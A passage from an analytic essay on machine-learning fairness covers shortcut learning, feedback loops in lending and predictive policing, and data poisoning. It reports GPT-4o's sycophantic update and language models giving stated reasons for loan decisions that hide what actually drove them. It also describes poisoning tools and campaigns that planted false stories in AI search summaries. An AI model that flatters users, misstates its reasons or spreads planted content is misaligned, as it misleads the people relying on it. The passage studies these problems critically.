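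To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 percent and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's rate, the network's score rose on new images from the same two hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 images with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the comparison with ranking by hospital doesn't depend on them.

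A patient at a hospital with many pneumonia cases is more likely to have the disease, and a good doctor already takes that into account. She orders an X-ray to find out about the patient's lungs, and if the network's score also includes the hospital's pneumonia rate, she will count that rate twice. At a hospital with little pneumonia, a patient who does have it may then go home untreated.

### Testing the groups where the pattern breaks

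The most direct way to find a shortcut is to sort the test cases into groups, including one where the suspected pattern breaks, and measure the model's accuracy on each. Suppose a shortcut works for 900 of 1,000 test cases, and the model gets 95 percent of those right and 40 percent of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 89.5 percent, but its worst-group accuracy is 40 percent.

The lender should test the model on past borrowers from the factory town who repaid. Some did even in the worst years, and a model that relies on the postcode will refuse many of them. If the test includes 100 such people, a measured accuracy of 40 percent is uncertain by about ten points either way, and with only ten people it would mean very little. The lender also has to suspect the postcode before it would think to run this test.

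### Changing one feature

A second test is to submit the nurse's application twice, changing only the postcode. If the decision changes, the postcode caused the change. This test is simple with a form but harder with free text, because rewriting one feature can easily alter others.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the test for language models acting as loan officers, recruiters and university admissions officers:

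1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests features that might influence a decision, such as tone or religion.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the feature and one with less. A judge model throws out features whose two versions differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A program collects the pairs in which the decisions differ. It flags the feature if significantly more of them go one way than the other, and if the written reasoning gives the feature as a reason in no more than 30 percent of them.

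The team tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Signs of good English raised three models' approval rates by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points, and a formal tone raised two models' rates by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Five models approved women slightly more often than men. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than others. In its written reasoning for two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the same debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other.

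The effects are small, but they strengthen the complaint about bad reasons. The refused applicant gets a respectable reason about her own debts, but it isn't what made the difference, so she can't contest what did. The complaint holds even though the models favoured women and minorities, because a man refused for being a man has the same grievance.

Arcuschin and colleagues say that a flagged feature is only a candidate for an audit, since it could be a legitimate consideration. Their method also misses some biases. It found 34 of the 40 that they secretly instructed a model to have, and it can test only the features that the first model proposes.

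Shortcuts also affect how chatbots learn. Developers commonly train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers, and *DynaCF* (2026) notes that this training can amplify the reward model's shortcuts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more like a list, and asked people which version they preferred. They then had reward models and chatbots judge the same pairs. Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

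The training data explains part of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time. That is barely more than half, but a model trained to use any predictive feature can develop a strong preference for jargon from it.

A strong preference isn't proof of a shortcut, though. The models nearly always chose lists, but so did people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers sometimes score higher because they contain more information. Agreement with people doesn't fully justify a model's preference either, since people picked the flattering version about half the time. A developer who thinks flattery is bad for users needs a standard other than what users choose.

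### Clustering explanations

Both tests begin with a suspicion. A third method helps developers find patterns that they hadn't thought of. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, review and extend it for medical models. With images it goes roughly as follows:

1. For every image, compute a heat map that shows which parts contributed most to the model's answer.
2. Group similar heat maps into clusters and look for odd ones.
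3. Show examples to an expert. If the heat lies on a plaster next to the mole and not on the mole, a dermatologist will notice at once.
4. From the examples that the expert marks, compute a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to plasters. Rank the remaining images by how far their activations point along it, much as the persona vector method ranks training examples.
5. Have the expert check the images at the top of the ranking, correct the labels and compute the direction again.

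Pahde and colleagues used the approach on skin images, chest X-rays and other medical data, where the suspect features included plasters, rulers and pacemakers. The expert confirms what the program found and also judges whether a model should use it, which a program that groups heat maps can't do. For example, an ink mark beside a mole has a medical meaning because dermatologists mark the moles that worry them, but the ink doesn't make the mole cancerous.

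The method works less well when the spurious feature has no specific location in the image, for example when one clinic's scanner makes every image slightly darker. A model may represent the colours of dangerous moles together with natural differences in skin tone, so a developer who tries to remove one may damage the other. Heat maps can also mislead developers about what a model relies on.

### Balancing the data

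Once developers know the groups, they can rebalance the training data. With groups of 900 and 100, they can discard 800 cases from the larger group or count each case in the smaller one nine times. Discarding wastes data. In Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 pictures, cutting all four groups to that size would leave only 224 of the 4,795 pictures. Weighting keeps all the data, but a large network can memorise those 56 pictures whatever their weight.

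Developers can also write new examples in which the pattern does not hold. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers from the training data and added a feature such as jargon to the rejected answer, so that the reward model was trained on more cases in which the answer with jargon was rejected. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and its general performance hardly changed. For flattery, however, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. The model had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, and the new examples widened that gap.

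### Minimising the worst group's loss

Sagawa and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for the parameters that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is a group and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in it. The expression to the right of "max" is the average loss from ordinary training, calculated separately for each group. A low loss on 900 easy cases can no longer offset a high loss on 100 hard ones.

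By itself this often changed little, because a network that has memorised every training example has almost no loss left in any group. On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men, worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent with either objective. The method worked once the researchers also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then reached 88.3 percent on the photographs and 86.0 percent on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell by a few points. Stopping early without the new objective sharply lowered worst-group accuracy, to only 6.7 percent on Waterbirds.

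The developer has to know which group each training example belongs to, but does not need to know the groups of the people the model will later assess. The method does not protect groups that nobody has defined. It is also risky with contaminated training data, because if many labels in a group are wrong, that group's loss will stay high and training will concentrate on fitting the errors.

### Retraining the last layer

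Kirichenko and colleagues found a less demanding remedy by examining what a network with a shortcut had learned. They trained one on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on the usual test pictures, but rose to 94 percent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise birds quite well, but its last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background.

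Developers keep every layer of the network except the last. They run a small set of held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group, through these layers and record the features that the layers compute. They then fit a new last layer to those features by logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Only the small set needs group labels, and the fitting is quick.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin. Nearly half of the harmless cases showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the cancers did, so the researchers pasted patches onto some cancer images to create the missing group. They retrained the last layer on a balanced set of 240 images.

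| Group | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Cancer, patch added | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Harmless, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |

The network now missed about 14 of every 100 cancers without a patch, down from 36, but it raised false alarms on about 22 of every 100 harmless cases without a patch, up from 6. Most patients would probably accept that trade-off for a first screening, though they might not if every alarm led to surgery. The worst-group figure alone doesn't show that the improvement came with more errors in another group.

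Retraining the last layer also didn't fully remove the shortcut. Le and colleagues found units that responded to the mole in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one, and the new last layer still used some of these units. A new last layer also can't use information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrain on features from all the layers, and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

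### When nobody knows the groups

If developers don't know the groups, they can try to guess them. A common approach is to train one model, treat the examples it gets wrong as likely exceptions to a shortcut, and train a second model that gives those examples more weight. According to Le and colleagues, such methods improve worst-group accuracy but do less well than methods that use group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues add that researchers still tune these methods on validation data with plenty of examples from the minority groups, so someone must already have identified those groups.

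Some of a model's mistakes are exceptions to a shortcut and others come from wrong labels, so this approach can also give extra weight to the label errors that confident learning is meant to remove. The lender would have to check the labels before training the second model.

Even a successful repair addresses only the shortcut that someone had in mind. *DynaCF* observes that many existing remedies for reward models rely on a predefined list of shortcuts, and *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can push training towards another. The lender could easily have this problem if it deleted the postcode, because its applications might still record the branch where each person applied, and the factory town's branch would identify the town's residents almost as well.

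## Feedback loops as injustice that institutions allow to grow

Even if the lender deletes both branch and postcode from its data, it has almost no recent evidence that people from the factory town repay, because it has refused nearly all of them for years.

On the institutional view, the wrong lies more in the feedback loop than in any single refusal. The lender acts on a prediction, its action determines which evidence it receives, and it then treats that evidence as support for the prediction. This can happen even if every record is true and every employee is fair-minded. The lender could find out whether it is mistaken, but it leaves the people it refuses to bear the consequences of not knowing.

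The loop could also change the town itself. If shops there close because they can't get credit, people really will default more often. The postcode would then be real evidence of risk, and the lender would have helped to cause the higher default rate that it holds against the nurse's neighbours.

An institution can be responsible for letting this injustice grow even if, as one could object, only people make decisions. Some manager may have chosen to retrain on these records, but no loan officer could have broken the cycle alone. Only the people who set the lender's policy could have done that.

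### Simulated patrols and real arrests

Most research on such feedback loops concerns predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) asked what would happen if the police in Oakland, California, used such software for drug crime. They used a national health survey and a computer-generated population that matched the city's demographics to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests clustered around two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

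Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program, on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. To test for a feedback loop, they added 20 percent to the recorded crimes wherever the program would have sent police, and used the extra crimes in later forecasts. The forecasts increasingly placed most crime in the areas the program had already targeted.

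None of this happened in actual policing. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, pointed out that the study did not involve predictions that police had used. The 20 percent figure was also an assumption.

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions with official findings of corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, police records from the periods of misconduct were available to predictive systems. In Chicago, the records went directly into the city's system. In Maricopa County, Arizona, too little information was public to establish whether the sheriff's records had reached the software that nearby police departments used.

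Some police records are false. Richardson and colleagues describe New York officers who planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. Those officers wanted arrests and weren't trying to mislead a model, so their records are contamination, not poisoning. The study documents what could go into predictive policing software, but not how that software changed patrols.

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyse in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas. A random draw decided whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose the areas, and the officers didn't know which. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's.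 Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but crime there was also roughly twice as high. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

This result is reassuring about a narrower question than the one Lum and Isaac asked. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so if both sent officers to the same neighbourhoods for the same bad reasons, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were themselves biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches. The algorithm also used only burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, and not arrests. They say that pessimism may be warranted for a system that uses arrests. (Mohler had developed PredPol's model, so he had a stake in the outcome.)

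*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a later investigation by The Markup as evidence that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This is a disparity in real use, but it doesn't prove a feedback loop without evidence that patrols directed by the software produced the records behind the disparity.

A newer simulation makes it harder to blame the software in particular. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) ran PredPol's model on crime records from Baltimore for 300 simulated days and compared it with hot spots policing, an older practice of sending police wherever recent crime has been densest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence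 in five. But Semsar and colleagues report that its bias grew faster overall, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some settings, the extra police went to white neighbourhoods.

If the older method has the same problem, the cause is how a department treats its own records as evidence. Lum and Isaac add that software makes this harder to challenge. A police chief can reasonably be asked to justify sending officers somewhere, but some of that accountability shifts to the computer when it seems scientific and race-neutral. In a 2016 news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Isaac said that such programs are "basically used as a tool to validate police decisions".

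### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn model from probability. One officer covers areas A and B. The urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it represents. If she finds a crime, she adds a ball of the same colour. The area she doesn't visit produces no new records.

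Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but A starts with 60 records and B with 40, perhaps because an earlier police chief preferred to patrol A. Let $x$ be A's share of the $n$ records. Since the patrols follow the records and crime is equal, the next record comes from A with probability $x$. A's expected share after that record is

$$x\cdot\frac{xn+1}{n+1} + (1-x)\cdot\frac{xn}{n+1} = \frac{x(n+1)}{n+1} = x$$

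The expected share stays at 60 percent however long the officer patrols. In any single run, the share varies at first and then settles, usually between 50 and 70 percent with this start. If A had started with 600 records and B with 400, it would usually settle between 57 and 63 percent, because a longer biased history keeps the share closer to its starting value. Nothing in the new data moves the share towards the correct value of 50 percent. If the officer had tossed a coin each day to choose her area, the new records would have shown that the areas were alike.

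Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. B should get 52.4 percent of the patrols. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ records so far, the odds that the next record comes from B are

$$\frac{n_B}{n_A}\cdot\frac{0.11}{0.10}$$

The odds that the next record comes from B rather than A are 1.1 times the ratio of B's existing records to A's, so that ratio tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with practically all the patrols. This takes extremely long in this simple version, where the ratio doubles, on average, only after A's records have multiplied about a thousandfold. The drift is faster if old records expire, as they do in PredPol, which uses a limited window of past data. One simulation used the two areas with the most drug incidents in Oakland's records and gave each record a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day.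 Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on one area, which should have received 56.7 percent of them.

Crimes that residents report are a partial remedy because the reports come in no matter where the officer is. If reported crimes match the true rates and count as much as discovered ones, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6 percent of the patrols in the example above, very close to the correct figure. This helps explain why a system that uses reported burglaries could behave much better than one that uses drug arrests. In their simulations of PredPol, though, even a large number of reported crimes did not remove the problem.

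The proposed remedy is to discard records from heavily patrolled areas more often. If an officer makes 900 patrols in area A and 100 in area B, and finds a crime on 10 percent of patrols in each, the officer records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records added to the data | 9 | 9 |

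The program filters records before they reach the forecasting software, keeping each one with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. The records it adds then reflect crime rates rather than patrols, and the forecasting software doesn't have to change. In 300 simulated years of PredPol, forecasts from filtered records fluctuated around the correct rates, while those from unfiltered records varied widely from run to run.

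The filter relies on patrols finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. If officers arrest people in A for conduct that they overlook in B, the records will still be wrong after filtering, and Ensign and colleagues concede that their solution might then fail. No filter can recover crimes that are missing from the records because the police seldom look for them. Richardson and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of households had been victims of white-collar crime, compared with 7.37 percent for property crime, yet predictive systems concentrate on street and property crime.

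### Loops that reduce bias

A feedback loop doesn't always make things worse. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five kinds of loop by what a system's decision changes. They simulated each on an imaginary website that recommends an item to two groups of users.

| Kind of loop | Example in lending | Result on the simulated website |
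|---|---|---|
| Sampling | People from a refused group stop applying | One group shrank from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users |
| Individual | A decision changes someone's real ability to repay | Users' interests became polarised |
| Feature | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappeared |
| Model | Only approved applicants produce new labels | Predictions improved quickly for one group and much later for the other |
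| Outcome | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Predictions became wrong for both groups |

Pagan and colleagues conclude that a feedback loop can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. The feature loop reduced it because every round added accurate information about what users liked. The model loop eventually corrected itself because random noise occasionally caused the website to show the item to people in the neglected group, and the website learned from their responses.

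These small examples use chosen starting conditions, so they can't establish which result is most common, but they show that a feedback loop isn't necessarily unjust. The lender's critics have to show that its loop preserves or enlarges an injustice, which depends on whether evidence against the model's predictions can enter the loop.

The lender can easily have several of these loops at once. If it retrains on approved loans, it has a model loop. If people in the factory town hear that it always refuses them and stop applying, it also has a sampling loop, and a random sample of applicants will no longer represent the town.

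### A chatbot that users liked too much

Feedback can also mislead a developer when the people affected give it willingly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The update added those marks to the reward signals, the scores that training tries to raise. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and together with other changes the new signal weakened the main one, which had been holding flattery in check. Users' reactions to one model's answers thus became training data for the next. (When models learn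 directly from text that other models wrote, no human reaction comes in between.)

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users could hardly have exposed the fault, because it relied on the same sort of approval that had caused the fault.

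Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its review process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials go well. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, invite some users to try versions early, and announce even subtle changes.

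This was one turn of a loop, and OpenAI's account doesn't show that the flattery had grown over several rounds. The account still supports the institutional view in one respect, because OpenAI did not blame the users who had clicked thumbs-up. It wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Unlike the nurse, those users had a say in what the model learned, and their feedback misled the training. An institution that lets people rate each answer is still responsible for deciding what the ratings mean.

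### Finding a loop

An institution can't find a feedback loop unless it knows which of its data resulted from its own actions. For every decision, it should log the model version, the score, the probability of making that decision, and how the outcome came to light. A police department, for example, would record whether officers discovered a crime on patrol or a resident reported it. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from web searches. Lum and Isaac recount that many people attribute its inflated estimates to Google's own search suggestions, which prompted people without flu to search for it. If Google had logged which searches followed a suggestion, it could have excluded them.

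To learn about the people it refused, the lender also needs to approve some loans at random, as Monedo did. Suppose it approves 100 randomly chosen applicants from the factory town whom the model would have refused. The model gave them an average repayment chance of 60 percent, but 88 of them repay. With 100 people, the margin of error is about six points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap. If the lender repeats this every year, it can also see whether the gap is growing.

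Checking against a source that doesn't depend on the decisions under examination is sometimes cheaper, as with the health survey that Lum and Isaac used. The lender could look up how the applicants it refused repaid other lenders, but if those lenders use similar models, they will have refused many of the same people. Residents' reports to the police aren't fully independent either. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported fewer of their crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever the actual crime rate.

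These three methods require data from a system already in use. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, propose a way to look for loops before release, by simulating many rounds of decisions:

1. The developer lists the choices under its control, such as the approval threshold, and the unknowns, such as how much a default lowers a credit score. It also chooses a measure of fairness.
2. For one combination of these, a program makes decisions about a simulated population, updates the population to reflect their effects, retrains the model if the real system would, and goes on to the next round.
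3. The program repeats the whole simulation with new random draws until the average result is stable.
4. It does the same for other combinations and ranks the choices and unknowns by how strongly they affect fairness over time.

Simulating a policy's effects over time can expose a well-meant policy that backfires. "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" describes a lender that approves more applicants from a group with low credit scores to close a gap. If many of them default, their scores fall further and the gap widens, even though the approval rates looked fair at the start.

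The result depends on what the developer assumes about people's behaviour. She and her colleagues answer that the purpose is to learn which choices matter, not to forecast exact outcomes. That is reasonable, but the method can miss a loop that nobody thought to include. It takes few enough resources that a developer has little excuse for skipping it, particularly since the EU's AI Act contains a rule on feedback loops.

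### Exploration and the people who pay for it

The random approvals that reveal a loop can also break it, because the lender can train the model on their outcomes. Computer scientists call this exploration, which means making some decisions in order to learn from them rather than because they look best. It is the most direct remedy, and the only one that produces evidence about people the model would always refuse.

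Approving some applicants at random also means deciding by lottery who gets a loan. Suppose the lender would otherwise refuse 1,000 applicants a year but approves 50 of them at random, and 20 percent of those 50 default. Forty people get a loan and repay it. Ten now have a default on their credit record, which will make their next loan harder to get. The other 950 applicants, who are similar, are refused only because they weren't drawn.

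A lottery can be defended because everyone in the draw has the same chance, and the alternative is a score that the lender has reason to distrust. The ten defaults are harder to justify, because those borrowers are harmed for information that mostly benefits the lender and later applicants. The lender could keep the trial loans small, tell people that they are part of a trial, leave out anyone who plainly couldn't afford the payments, and agree not to report defaults to the credit bureaus.

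Random decisions are harder to justify in policing than in lending, where the applicants have asked for a loan. Lum and Isaac point to research that links heavier police scrutiny with worse mental and physical health, and note that every extra contact is another opportunity for police violence. Random patrols would impose some of these harms on people against whom there is no evidence. Sending a patrol car down a randomly chosen street is much milder than stopping random people, and some residents would welcome it, but a department that can learn the same thing from a survey of victims should use the survey.

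### Reweighting what the system collected

Reweighting uses the log to correct data that an institution already has. If the lender approved applicants of a certain kind with a probability of 10 percent, it counts each of their loans ten times, so that those approved also represent the nine in ten it refused. The filter for patrol records works on the same principle, except that it discards common records instead of counting rare ones more heavily.

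Reweighting can't replace exploration. If the probability of approval was zero, there are no repayment records to reweight. If it was 2 percent, each loan counts 50 times, so a single unlucky default can dominate the estimate for a small town. The lender should therefore set a minimum chance of approval for all applicants who could afford the loan, and reweight the records afterwards.

Reweighting also corrects only for who got into the data. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) observes that Ensign and colleagues' filter addresses loops from arrest data, and argues that police need a method for addressing racial bias from any source. Reweighting would leave the lender's 300 reversed labels wrong and might count some of them ten times.

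### Withdrawal

An institution can also stop using the system. OpenAI did so within days, which was easier because it still had the previous version. Police departments took longer. Los Angeles gave up PredPol in the spring of 2020 after about a decade, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

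Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent to ignore accurate crime forecasts for fear of possible bias. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. It is therefore unclear from this trial whether a city that withdraws such a system loses a real benefit.

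The practice has continued elsewhere in another form. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol program that scans licence plate reader records and uses driving patterns to flag vehicles for officers to pull over. If such a program learns from the results of its stops, it is very important that officers also record the stops that turn up nothing.

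Withdrawing the software doesn't remove the records. Richardson and colleagues note that courts that order reforms of a police department pay little or no attention to the data left over from its unlawful conduct, which can go on shaping later systems. In the Baltimore simulation, the older method that a city might return to also had a feedback loop. If the lender scrapped its model and gave the same archive to its loan officers, they would probably refuse the factory town too.

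## Poisoning as justified protest

Suppose the lender's employee invents her 50 borrowers to help the factory town, after the board has ignored her warnings about the feedback loop. On one view she has committed no ethical failure, because some deliberate poisoning is justified protest.

Her case is a hard one to start with because the archive doesn't belong to her. A painter who alters only her own pictures has a stronger claim to justified protest.

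### Artists who never gave permission

Developers train image generators on hundreds of millions or even billions of pictures, most of them scraped from the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how little a painter can do about this. She can join an opt-out list or ask crawlers to stay off her website, usually in a robots.txt file. Developers can ignore both, and she has no reliable way to find out whether they did.

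Shan and colleagues therefore released a tool, also called Nightshade, that changes a picture in ways people can't see but that mislead a model trained on it. A model that learns from enough altered pictures of dogs will draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days.

A painter who poisons images of her own work owns what she alters and deceives nobody who looks at it, and a developer can avoid the damage by not taking it. *Data poisoning* (Thomson and Angus, 2023) suggests seeing the practice as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights. The technique also has uses that few people would call sabotage. The Australian Federal Police and Monash University are developing a tool that alters pictures to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or abuse material, according to the police force's *AFP and Monash University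 poison data to combat AI-generative crime*.

Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who objected to programmers' talk of "bugs", has defended a similar tactic. In *Obfuscation* (2015), she and Finn Brunton discuss people who can't avoid being watched or find out what happens to their data, and who therefore add misleading information to it. The browser extension TrackMeNot, for example, hides a person's real web searches among fake ones. Brunton and Nissenbaum take seriously the objection that this is dishonest and pollutes data that others may need. They answer that whether it is justified depends on what the data are for and whether the person has a less harmful way to resist.

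SugarRhi~'s *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE* (2026), a campaigner's list of tools, includes both TrackMeNot and Nightshade, but the two protect people differently. TrackMeNot's fake searches obscure a user's real ones even if nobody else uses the extension. Anyone can still copy a picture altered with Nightshade, so the alteration protects the painter only if developers fear damage to their models enough to leave the picture alone.

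### Salt in the sugar bowl

In April 2026, Tanner and two other Monash University researchers argued more broadly, in an article for The Conversation republished by Stuff, that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies operate with state approval in ways that violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. They compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat in Alabama, and with sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel staff putting salt in sugar bowls and farm workers breaking machinery.

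The comparison with Parks is weak, because she acted openly and damaged nothing. The hotel workers are a much closer comparison, since their salt ends up in the coffee of guests who didn't set the workers' wages. But those guests will notice the salt at the first sip, while someone who gets a subtly wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice the error. Tanner and colleagues concede that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

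### Defending a picture and damaging a model

Some tools, such as Glaze, affect only people who misuse a particular artist's work. Glaze is meant to stop them from adapting their own copy of a model to imitate that artist. Nightshade, by contrast, changes the underlying model for everyone who uses it.

Shan and colleagues tested this by updating existing image generators with 100,000 new pictures. About 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt one concept, and the damage spread to related ones. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky", and poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures in the style of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. When the team used 25,000 altered pictures, at least a fifth of the new material, to poison 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, the model could no longer produce meaningful images.

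*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into 'Poison' for Generative AI Image Engines* reports that the Nightshade team said its goal was "not to break models" but to make unlicensed training expensive enough that developers would prefer to buy licences. The tool does not prevent other uses, and Thomson and Angus point out that some people might use it simply to disrupt a service.

One way to tell defence from attack is to ask how the protester would feel if developers learned to recognise the poison and discard it. Shan and colleagues say that Nightshade would then work as a "do-not-train" filter. That would satisfy a painter who wanted their work left out of training, but disappoint someone who wanted the model to fail.

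Poison Fountain launched in January 2026 with a statement that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. The service generates an endless supply of false text and faulty code for website owners to feed to AI companies' crawlers. This material isn't anyone's creative work, so the service doesn't defend creative work.

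Poison Fountain also doesn't spare developers who ask permission. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the service's own address answers every request with generated material, even one for robots.txt. A developer whose crawler checks that file first therefore can't learn from it that the crawler is unwelcome. Poison Fountain's operators can't claim, as the painter can, that their material will cause trouble only for people who disregarded their wishes.

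They could reply that the survival of humanity matters more than how crawlers behave. If the threat is as serious as they believe, it would justify a good deal, but it would justify poisoning only if poisoning reduced the threat. A model trained on faulty code is less reliable, but that doesn't make it safer.

### False stories in live answers

Other campaigns use ordinary forum posts. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 46,000 followers, post false stories for AI systems to pick up. In one of these stories, from June 2026, President Trump died of rabies after Vice President Vance bit him. For a time, users who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo got AI summaries saying that the president was dead, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Schurter (2026) writes in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* that the participants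 wanted to draw attention to problems with AI.

This was almost certainly not poisoning in the sense used here, because it didn't require training. An AI search tool looks up current web pages and gives them to an already trained model to summarise. Dellinger (2026) notes in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that DuckDuckGo's tool relied on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. He reported the false answer on 25 June, 18 days after the president's supposed death, and the companies could hardly have trained new models on the posts and released them by then.

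Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes an even faster case. A journalist published an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Despite the title, that speed suggests the chatbots looked the page up live rather than learning it in training. A search company can correct such an answer by ignoring the page, which is much easier than removing a fault that a model has learned. Forum posts may also enter later training sets, but nobody has measured whether these did or what effect they had.

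In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that this kind of manipulation counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. His example is a cat named Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, which Google's AI summaries described as wearing a top hat and speaking Cantonese. It is hard to see how getting such claims into AI summaries helps artists.

The rabies story was a fairly effective demonstration, though. It was absurd and easy to check, and it showed that a search company would repeat an unverified forum post about the death of a president. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire. A plausible false story about the dose of a medicine could not be excused as satire.

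### What has reached the models

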